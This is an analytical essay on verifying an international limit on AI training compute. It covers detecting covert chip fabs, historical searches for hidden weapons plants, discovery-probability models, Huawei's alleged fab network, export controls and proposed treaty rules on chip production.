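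The finished chips could also reveal the plant. Baker reasons that any chip at an undeclared location either came from secret production or went missing from declared production. If every declared plant can account for all its chips, an unregistered accelerator is strong evidence of a secret plant. Engineers could dissect the chip to find out which process made it, and compare it with samples from known fabs.

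In practice, the accounts would have gaps. Given the scale of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, an unaccounted-for chip could easily have been smuggled rather than made in an undeclared plant. A chip with an unfamiliar design or manufacturing process would be much better evidence of such a plant than an unaccounted-for Nvidia processor, but inspectors would still have to find the plant.

### Comparison with a hidden data centre

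*How to Catch a GPU* argues that a covert fab would always be larger and easier to detect than the hidden data centres that matter under the same training limit. The comparison below is between the small 5 nm-class plant and a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably identify. The plant figures are the rough estimates made earlier, and the times and staff numbers are also approximate.

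| | Small 5 nm-class plant | Data centre, 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10–20 megawatts | About 10 megawatts |
| Floor area | 3,000 m² of cleanroom, plus support areas | About 2,000 m² |
| Time to build | 2–3 years, then tuning | Months to 2 years |
| Regular deliveries | Wafers, gases, resists, parts and memory | Replacement hardware |
| Staff | Several hundred | A few dozen |

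From above, the small plant and the data centre might look similar. The data centre is recognisable by its large bank of cooling towers on a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an automated classifier for satellite images that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that its threshold depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The small plant would produce at least as much heat as the data centre, so it should be about as conspicuous, and its exhausts and chemical tanks would provide further clues.

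An undeclared chip plant would probably be easier to find than an undeclared data centre, mainly for reasons other than size. The plant needs regular deliveries and repairs, while a data centre can run for months with few visitors once its chips are in place. The plant also depends on machines that only a few firms make, whereas many suppliers sell data-centre equipment. Many more people have to know about the plant, and for longer.

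Most importantly, a secret plant would also need a secret data centre, because the chips have to run somewhere. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the 5 nm-class plant's output would need another 30 megawatts of data-centre capacity every month. After a year, the total would be 360 megawatts, more than three times the power draw of one of TSMC's Arizona fabs. A project that wanted to keep its computing below 10 megawatts would have to stop production after ten days. Stealing or smuggling 10,000 chips would be much easier than building a fab to make them.

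Even if a project spread its chips over many small sites, it would have to hide the links between those sites as well as the plant. The comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore seems right, though mainly because a fab needs so many outside supplies and so many people.

### How early inspectors would have to find a plant

Discovering an undeclared plant helps only if other governments still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower that might cheat, where the time to respond is the time the follower needs to catch up. In the main example, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months. One that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. Cooperation breaks down after about 19 months, when the time to respond falls below 6.9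 months, because deterring a cheat then takes more monitoring than the countries would be willing to pay for.

Gan calls these numbers illustrative. They also assume that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a halt to chip production would give governments more time. Still, a response time of about six months is a useful standard for judging the methods in the table.

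Satellites, tool records and recruitment could reveal a new plant two or three years before it delivered a chip, leaving plenty of time for inspections and disputes. Examining chips in use would help far less. The 5 nm-class plant's chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP within a little over two months of the first delivery, so the forbidden model might already exist by the time anyone examined a chip. Hard cases that shorten construction are more worrying than those that only make the building smaller, because they reduce the warning time.

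### A state with its own toolmakers

Tool records work best when the suspected state has to buy its machines abroad. If China's own DUV machines became reliable, foreign sales and service records would be no help, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to monitor the factories that build those machines.

The claim that secret construction is infeasible looks weakest for China. SMIC already makes 7 nm-class chips in large plants, so China has the knowledge to build another, and it could use foreign machines it already owns. Whether it could also hide the plant depends on satellites, informants and control of memory chips. The claim is much more convincing for a country without a chip industry, which would have to import every machine and most of the skilled staff. Even China still lacks a working EUV production line for frontier chips.

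### Older plants and stockpiled tools

Converting an older fab would avoid most of the traces left by building a new one. The building, the power supply and many of the staff would already be there, and deliveries of gases and wafers would be routine. A 28 nm fab would often have immersion DUV machines too. It would still need new masks, more etching and deposition tools, and a long period of tuning. But the transfer of American tools to SMIC from other Chinese companies suggests that machines can move between fabs without being detected quickly.

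If the list of declared plants included every fab with immersion lithography, inspectors could visit them at short notice and compare their tools with what the stated process needs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check data centre designs for hidden rooms, and the same check would make sense for old fabs. Exempting old fabs to reduce inspections would leave open the easiest route to a secret plant.

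Tools bought before an agreement could also equip an undeclared plant. Huawei bought $7.3 billion of equipment in 2024, about eight times the cost of the small plant's tools. But the sellers still have records of these machines, and a treaty could require owners to show inspectors each one, including those still in crates, before it allowed any further sales.

A plant could not run for long on stockpiled photoresist, which often lasts less than a year even when refrigerated. HBM keeps much better. At five stacks per accelerator, a reserve of one million stacks would supply the small 7 nm-class plant for almost three years.

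### Poor yields and automation

A government willing to accept very low yields could spend less time tuning the process, which would make a small line more attractive. Small lines can run very advanced processes. In 2021, IBM made a 2 nm test chip at a research site in Albany, New York. But equipment suppliers openly helped IBM, and a few working test chips are much easier to make than thousands of large dies a month.

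A plant could skip only so much tuning, because if each of 500 process steps ruined 1% of the dies, fewer than 1% would survive. The plant would have to perfect nearly every step before it produced anything useful. Each full run takes up to four months, which allows about three consecutive attempts a year, although engineers can test small groups of steps much faster.

Automation would weaken the evidence from people much more than the evidence from machines. Modern fabs already move wafers by overhead rail, so most of the remaining staff maintain machines or solve problems. Suppose better software cut the number of people who knew the secret from 500 to 100. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it each year, the chance of exposure over five years would fall from 92% to 39%. But software cannot unpack a pump or replace a worn part, and the suppliers' engineers might still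 have to visit.

### A falling training limit

*How to Catch a GPU* accepts that covert fabs will become feasible as the computation needed for a violation falls. The table shows how many wafers a secret project would have to process to exceed various limits within three months of getting all its chips running. It assumes 60 dies per wafer and chips running at half their full 16-bit speed. The 5 nm and 7 nm columns use the yields from the earlier examples, and the 12–16 nm column assumes a chip like Nvidia's V100 and a 50% yield.

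| Training limit | H100-equivalents needed | Wafers, 5 nm-class | Wafers, 7 nm-class | Wafers, 12–16 nm-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 250,000 | 8,500 | 53,000 | 65,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 25,000 | 850 | 5,300 | 6,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,500 | 85 | 530 | 650 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 250 | 9 | 53 | 65 |

At the loosest limit, the small 7 nm-class plant would need more than four years to make enough chips, so a secret project would probably want a much larger plant. At MIRI's limit, a research laboratory could process enough wafers in a few months. The older 12–16 nm process does almost as well as the 7 nm-class one because its yield is much higher. This seriously weakens the argument from complexity, since more companies can make 12–16 nm chips and none of them needs EUV to do it.

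A project that needs only 250 H100-equivalents has little reason to build a plant. That is about 0.0005% of the world's current stock, and far fewer chips than smugglers have already moved. Under a strict limit, hidden clusters are therefore a more urgent problem than undeclared plants, as *How to Catch a GPU* argues.

Ordinary devices could eventually make a secret plant unnecessary too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody could secretly recruit so many devices. But if the computation needed to train a model of the same ability fell threefold a year, the share of devices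 needed would drop to 0.02% to 0.04% after five years.

Secret plants could matter more in a long pause. One participant in the AI 2040 discussion expects most accelerators to fail after about five years, and if inspectors had closed the other plants, a small one with an old process might be the only source of replacements. But secret plants would matter more only if governments also slowed the improvement of algorithms. If the compute needed to train a given system instead fell by a factor of three each year for ten years, a single surviving H100 could take about six weeks to train a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

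## What past searches for hidden plants show

No treaty has ever limited AI chips, so nobody has had to search for a secret fab that violated one. The closest evidence comes from secret weapons plants, which, like fabs, took years to build and needed many skilled workers. A search succeeds if outsiders discover the plant well before it produces anything useful. The dates below are approximate because governments rarely disclose when secret projects began.

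| Case | Construction began | Outsiders found out | First output | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment at Tarmiya | About 1987 | Mid-1991, after 4 years | Small amounts in 1990; bomb quantities expected by the mid-1990s | A defector and inspectors, after a war |
| Iran, enrichment at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002, after 2 years | 2006, after 6 years | An exile group, and probably spies before it |
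| Iran, enrichment at Fordow | About 2006 | September 2009 at the latest, after 3 years | December 2011, after 5 years | Intelligence agencies |
| Syria, reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | Early 2007, after 6 years | None; the reactor was almost ready in 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973 (a major expansion) | October 1989, after 16 years | 1979 at the latest, after 6 years | Defectors |

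In all four nuclear cases, outsiders found the plant before it had made enough material for a bomb. The margin was widest at Natanz, which first enriched uranium about four years after its discovery, and narrowest in Syria, at perhaps a year. The Soviet programme made weapons for at least a decade before anyone outside knew its real size.

### Iraq's enrichment plants

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981. Iraq then worked secretly to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. One of its methods, electromagnetic separation, uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then largely abandoned it as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to revive it.

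Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear site south of Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared but had no routine access to the other buildings. A second secret project, which used gas diffusion, occupied three large buildings there from 1982 to mid-1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Some staff were uneasy about working there because Israel had already complained about the number of buildings. Outsiders could see the site but did not know what much of it was for.

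Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 gave inspectors far wider powers. During the second inspection, the Iraqis removed equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs of this equipment helped convince the team that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme, the IAEA reported that year. Inspectors later identified two industrial-scale plants. Dust that they had wiped from surfaces contradicted Iraq's innocent explanations.

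The programme would have produced large amounts of weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraq was also developing centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas. It planned to run 100 of them together in 1993 and 500 in 1996, according to a United Nations report. The centrifuge site was not attacked during the war.

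Inspectors discovered the enrichment plants early enough only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost. Otherwise, they would probably have kept visiting Tuwaitha for several more years without learning about the plants.

Inspectors with wide powers also followed false leads. In early 1992, they searched an industrial site north of Baghdad after a tip that it had an underground reactor for making plutonium. They found no underground facility, according to another United Nations report. Because the inspectors had free access, checking the tip took part of one trip, whereas under an ordinary treaty a suspected state could have argued about the visit for months.

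### Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

In August 2002, an exile opposition group revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it had broken no rule by keeping quiet. Under the agreement it then had with the IAEA, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. If a chip agreement required declarations only when a plant received its first wafers, a country could make the same excuse, so the duty to declare would have to begin with the decision to build.

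Natanz first enriched uranium in 2006, four years after its discovery. Part of that gap came from a suspension that Iran had agreed with European governments, so an uninterrupted project would have given less warning.

Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 planned for Natanz. American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it, but their intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time. Its small size and underground site therefore did not keep it secret, although the agencies already had good reason to watch Iran closely.

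Natanz and Fordow both enriched uranium for years after they were discovered, under sanctions and later under a negotiated limit, until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Syria's reactor was discovered with much less time to spare. Satellites had photographed a plain, box-shaped building in the eastern desert for years, but it had no cooling tower or other obvious sign of a reactor. In early 2007, Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor similar to North Korea's. Israel destroyed the reactor that September. American officials later said it had been close to starting up but would have needed perhaps another year to produce enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA knew nothing about the reactor until the United States briefed it in April 2008.

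A secret fab would have to be found sooner after it started running than a secret nuclear plant. An enrichment plant or reactor has to run for many months to make enough material for one bomb, while the small 5 nm-class plant in the earlier examples would produce enough chips in a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 hours.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and greatly expanded its biological weapons work the following year. It ran much of the expansion through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which eventually employed at least 30,000 people. The convention had no inspections, and factories and institutes that made vaccines or antibiotics gave the programme plausible cover.

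A 1979 accident should have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The scale of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and described much more of the programme.

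This case is a reason not to count on a secret leaking just because many people know it. Biopreparat employed 30,000 people over 16 years, or 480,000 person-years, and had one senior defector, at the end. If everyone had known the secret, the chance of a decisive leak would have been about one in 480,000 per person per year. At that rate, a fab with 500 employees would have a 0.5% chance of exposure over five years, compared with 92% at the one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier.

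The comparison is too pessimistic, because many Biopreparat employees did not know what their work was for. If only a tenth knew, the fab's chance of exposure rises to about 5%. That is still low, but it is based on a country that made foreign travel and contact with foreigners unusually difficult.

People nonetheless supplied the decisive evidence in most of these cases. Satellites were better at checking a tip than at recognising an unfamiliar plant without one. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance, five include whistleblower protection, and four include spies or interviews. These cases suggest that informants deserve at least as much attention as satellites.

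### The Additional Protocol

Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a bomb while its declared sites passed inspection, and that governments responded by strengthening the whole system. In the early 1990s, the IAEA's governing board asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, and affirmed the agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites. Inspectors also began to systematically use tips from national intelligence agencies.

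The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research without nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there within two hours. They may also take environmental samples, like the dust that undermined Iraq's explanations.

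Over 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary. Syria never brought one into force. Iran applied one provisionally from late 2003 and stopped in February 2006, around the time construction at Fordow began. The protocol has no known major failures, but this may be partly because governments that plan to cheat have good reason to refuse it.

Even with stronger rules, inspectors are more reliable at checking declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* concluded that declarations about stocks at declared sites could be verified with high confidence, but that a state might still keep hidden stocks or make new material in secret.

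A chip agreement could include similar powers from the start, instead of waiting for a failure like the one in Iraq.

### The plants alleged to belong to Huawei

Many analysts believe that Huawei controls a network of Chinese chip plants that officially belong to other companies. No treaty was involved, and Huawei had no duty to declare the plants to anyone abroad. But American export rules restricted sales to Huawei by name, so it mattered who controlled each plant.

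The first prominent warning came in August 2023 from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group in Washington. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the association claimed that Huawei had entered chip production in 2022, bought at least two existing plants and begun building three others, with an estimated $30 billion in government funding. SupplyChainBrain explained that plants under other companies' names could buy American tools that suppliers could not sell to Huawei.

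Patel and colleagues then estimated that $7.3 billion in foreign equipment went to the network in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of it came from American companies. They also found it suspicious that Pengjin, a start-up making gallium nitride chips, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the US Entity List. Pengjin could import nearly all the machines that PXW could not.

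Their figures also leave the boundary of the network uncertain. They said the $7.3 billion was 27% more than the year before, which implies about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024 together. In a later analysis, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools for its own plants and for reverse engineering. The two totals may cover different companies or different purchases.

In May 2025, the Financial Times identified three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It relied on people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that the complex had been under construction since 2022. Two of the plants reportedly belong to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure,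 according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. Huawei denies links with either company, but industry experts say it supports them with money, staff and technology, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

The figure of 11 fabs also dates from 2025, though it spread again in 2026. Tsai and Li reported in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, citing two South Korean outlets, that Huawei controlled seven companies with a total of 11 fabs, and perhaps 20 sites if research centres are included. One insider told the Korean press, "Even among factory employees, there's talk that Huawei is operating them." The count is imprecise, because the same article attributes only nine production fabs to the companies it names. The article's sources also thought the plant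 that the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SwaySure.

In July 2026, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* repeated the claim of at least 11 fabs, along with Huawei's denial, in a story about a possible new memory plant. According to tbreak, the details of that plant came from a single account on X, so the repetition adds little to the evidence from 2025. Huawei's position has not changed since August 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Financial Express' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025).

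The buildings were visible, but who controlled them and what they were for was hidden. The companies that officially owned them had names and addresses, and most of these companies belonged to local state bodies. Outsiders also could not tell whether machines sold to one company stayed there.

The warning came early, about a year after construction began at Guanlan. Huawei reportedly aimed to start production at a plant dedicated to AI chips at the end of 2025, more than two years later. Washington responded slowly, adding SiEn, Pensun and SwaySure, three of the alleged affiliates, to the Entity List in December 2024, 16 months after the warning. By then the network had bought billions of dollars' worth of tools.

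A treaty that covered every capable plant, whoever owned it, would make much of this dispute irrelevant. Inspectors could visit Pengjin's cleanroom without first proving that Huawei controlled Pengjin. But the case offers little evidence about whether they would find a plant that a government had disguised, since nobody tried to make the factories in Guanlan look like something else.

### The chance of discovery over a four-year build

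Suppose outsiders have the same chance, p, of discovering a secret plant in each year of its construction. Over t years:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If the chance of discovering the plant is 30% each year, the chance that it stays secret for four years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The chance of discovering it within that time is 76%.

| Yearly chance | Found within 2 years | Found within 4 years | Found within 6 years |
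|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 74% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 98% |

Outsiders would need about a 53% chance of finding the plant each year to be 95% sure of finding it within four years. They also need time to respond. If a response takes six months, they have to find the plant within three and a half years, and with a 30% chance each year, their overall chance of doing so falls to 71%. If a response takes 16 months, as the listing of Huawei's alleged affiliates did, the overall chance is 61%.

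The 30% is only an illustration, as nobody seems to have published a yearly rate for secret fabs. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert AI projects in general and says its team members had different intuitions.

The historical cases give a very rough check. Outsiders made the four nuclear discoveries in about 15 years of construction and operation combined, or about 27% a year. Including the Soviet programme, there were five discoveries in 31 years, or 16% a year. The chance of finding a plant within four years would be 71% at the first rate and 51% at the second. Neither figure is reliable, because the cases differ so much and Iraq's plants were found only because of a war.

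The formula also assumes that every plant is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all secret plants are poorly hidden, with a 60% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are never found. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30%, but over four years it is only 49%. The longer a secret plant goes undiscovered, the more likely it is to be one of the well-hidden ones.

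### Methods that fail together

The same problem affects combinations of methods. Suppose satellites, tool records and informants each have a 40% chance of revealing a plant while it is being built. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

Now suppose the government has a 50% chance of finding a cover story good enough to defeat all three methods. If it doesn't find one, each method has an 80% chance of success. Each method still works 40% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50%.

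| Methods used | All independent | One cover story can defeat all |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 40% | 40% |
| Satellites and tool records | 64% | 48% |
| Satellites, tool records and informants | 78% | 50% |

The third method adds 14 percentage points in one case and less than two in the other. The claim that a plant makes ordinary phone chips would be such a cover story. It would explain the building in a satellite image, the delivery of lithography machines and the hiring of engineers, and most of the staff might believe it. Inspectors would gain more from a method that this story could not explain away, such as a full account of HBM stacks, than from better satellite images.

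### What the record leaves out

The table includes only plants that were eventually found, so the calculated discovery rates are probably too high. Adding one undiscovered nuclear plant that had existed for ten years would lower the rate for the nuclear cases from 27% to 16% a year.

In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. North Korea had installed them in an existing building, and outsiders had not publicly identified the hall before the government chose to reveal it. A fab inside a converted factory might be similarly hard to notice.

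Chipmaking has no equivalent of radioactive traces. At Turquzabad in Iran, the IAEA found uranium particles at a site that the government had never declared. A June 2025 resolution by the agency's board said that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018 and then removed it, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Residues in a former fab might prove that it had made chips, but making ordinary chips would leave much the same residues as making accelerators.

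This advantage is limited, because the particles are most useful once inspectors know where to look. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a review of methods for sensing nuclear activity in the environment, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. It listed high costs, the limits of detectors and simple countermeasures among the reasons.

Fabs are easier to find than centrifuge plants in another way. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues, citing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. No country has built an advanced fab that way, so toolmakers' records could reveal a secret fab in most countries, though less reliably in China.

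Secret plants may also become easier or harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in detecting nuclear programmes to the difficulty of obtaining bomb material and the visibility of large plants. It simulates how AI might help both states hiding programmes and those trying to detect them, and warns that secret programmes become more likely if weapons-building technology improves faster than detection technology. Better software could similarly help a state tune a secret fab with fewer engineers, while helping inspectors compare satellite images with trade records. Discovery rates from 1991 or 2009 are a weak basis for predicting which side would benefit more.

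## Dealing with production that cannot be monitored

A plant can keep operating outside any control after it is found. Natanz and Fordow enriched uranium for years after outsiders discovered them, and the locations of SMIC's fabs are publicly known. An agreement therefore needs a way to deal with plants whose hosts refuse inspectors and plants whose output inspectors cannot yet count. The possible responses range from refusing to sell a plant new machines to destroying it. Governments already use the mildest responses against China's chip industry, though for commercial and military reasons unrelated to a pause.

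### Denying machines, parts and servicing

Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. All three governments restrict exports to China, but the American rules go furthest, as McGuire found in a comparison from November 2025:

| What a company might supply | American rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on the countrywide lists, such as EUV machines | Barred throughout China | Barred throughout China |
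| Other tools for an advanced Chinese fab | Barred | Some barred, many allowed |
| Servicing at an advanced Chinese fab | Barred | Largely allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most of them | Largely allowed |

The countrywide lists omit some immersion DUV machines, which only Dutch and Japanese firms export. Since December 2024, American rules have also covered foreign tools that contain American parts or depend on American technology, as practically all do. But these rules exempt 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

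The gap remained open in 2026. Van Gerven (2026) described the Dutch limits on immersion machines as partial in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including models they could no longer sell there.

China has used the gap to stock up on immersion machines. McGuire reports that it bought 90 from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. At the speed of ASML's best model, 90 machines could print over 300,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, five times SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. Many of them print memory and older chips instead, but China would already have a large reserve if new machines were banned.

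In its 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China contrasts this buying spree with the ban on EUV machines, which has covered the whole country since 2019 and has held. The committee found two main gaps in the other equipment controls. First, many rules apply only to named fabs. Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker, is reportedly preparing a 7 nm line at a fab that neither Washington nor its allies had listed, and the fab may have all its tools by the time they agree to list it. The second gap is servicing, which can keep a restricted plant running long after the original sale.

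### What happens to a plant without servicing

A lithography machine needs regular repairs, replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers. Without them, its light source and optics wear out and its moving parts drift from their settings. Yield would probably fall before any machine stopped. A 7 nm-class wafer goes through about 40 immersion exposures. If each exposure ruins 0.2% of the dies, 92% survive, but if worn machines raise that loss to 1%, only 67% do.

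Machines would then start to break down, and engineers would take parts from some to keep others running. If, for illustration, a fab lost 5% of its working machines each month, it would have 54% of them after a year and 29% after two. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but gives no estimate of how long they would last.

Some evidence suggests a slower decline. American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 controls, but SMIC has still expanded, though Dutch and Japanese firms continued to help. The committee also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had used second-hand components and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7 nm production.

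If SMIC began with 60,000 advanced wafers a month, even the faster decline would leave it 29% of that, or about 17,000. At the yields assumed for the small 7 nm-class plant, these would make more than 80,000 H100-equivalents a month. Denial can slow a large chip industry and perhaps prevent a new one, but it cannot stop a forbidden project that already has plants.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, the American bill to close these gaps, had not become law by early December 2026. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called on allies to require licences for servicing covered Chinese fabs and to refuse those licences as a matter of policy. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that negotiators later dropped the policy of refusal but kept the licence requirement. The revised bill would still stop foreign firms from selling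 to plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that Washington has cut off from American tools.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the measure. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed it on 3 December, which was the last approval it needed to join the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But five days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the measure too broad and thought it might have to wait until the next year.

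The loudest objections to the MATCH Act come from Europe. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

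ASML also argues that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the analysis in American Affairs reached much the same conclusion about earlier controls. A cut-off could also hurt consumers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting off ASML's tools or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices during a shortage.

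A coalition enforcing a pause would need many of the same governments to accept much larger losses. They might do so if they believed AI threatened their survival, but the dispute over servicing shows how much they resent having Washington decide for them.

### Rules for transfers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would replace these national rules with common ones. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article VI, together with an exemption in paragraph 6, treat members and non-members very differently:

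| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approved by default, and tracked | Refused by default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Refused by default |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

These rules would take effect slowly because they leave existing plants alone. They are also meant to make membership attractive, since only members could expect to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

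The two kinds of equipment are hard to tell apart, because the same lithography machine can print phone chips or accelerators. If the annex classified machines by their declared purpose, a member could import them freely for phone chips and convert the production line to accelerators later. If it classified them by what they could make, Washington and Beijing could each veto the sale of almost any advanced lithography machine to South Korea, Germany or Japan. The second rule is much safer, but it would give two governments power over the whole advanced chip industry, and other members would surely object.

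### Annual limits on production

To guard against breakout, paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, with an allowance for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

Suppose the Council wanted to hold the world's stock at 50 million H100-equivalents. If each chip lasts four years, plants would have to make 12.5 million a year. At the recent growth rate, the five main suppliers would sell about 11 million in the last quarter of 2026, or 45 million a year. The limit would therefore leave almost three-quarters of current capacity idle or making something else.

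That idle capacity weakens the rule, because a state that withdrew could quickly restart it. To lengthen breakout time, the Council would have to remove machines as well as limit output. It would also need to set the limit in H100-equivalents, or plants could add computing power without exceeding the limit by making the same number of faster chips.

Countries are most likely to quarrel over their shares, because Paragraph 7 sets a total but does not divide it among them. China could argue for a share in proportion to its population or economy, while the United States could argue for one in proportion to existing production, and each could block the other's proposal.

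### Halting a plant

Paragraph 2 requires any plant where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepts the monitoring. This gives the host a strong reason to cooperate, because delaying inspectors costs the plant money instead of giving it time to make uncounted chips.

Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly every accelerator plant in the world on the first day, because none of them yet has treaty monitoring. A delay like the one over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk would cost TSMC's customers a great deal. Governments would probably install the counters before the treaty took effect, or accept rough counts for the first few months.

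A halt also needs checking, and inspectors can do this even at a plant whose production they cannot monitor, because it is much easier to confirm that a line is idle than to work out what a running line makes. They could seal the lithography machines, check that no wafer carriers are moving and compare stocks of blank wafers between visits. Electricity readings would be less useful, because a fab normally runs its air handling to keep the cleanroom clean even when production stops.

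Accelerators use only a small share of leading-edge wafers, so shutting down whole production lines to stop them would mostly stop phone, PC and networking chips. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on these other chips, but inspectors must be inside the plant to tell them apart from accelerators.

If governments could not get that access, they could halt HBM production and accelerator packaging but let the wafer lines run. Phone and PC makers might even gain, since memory makers could switch HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, and CSIS reports that many people expect the memory shortage to last well into the 2030s.

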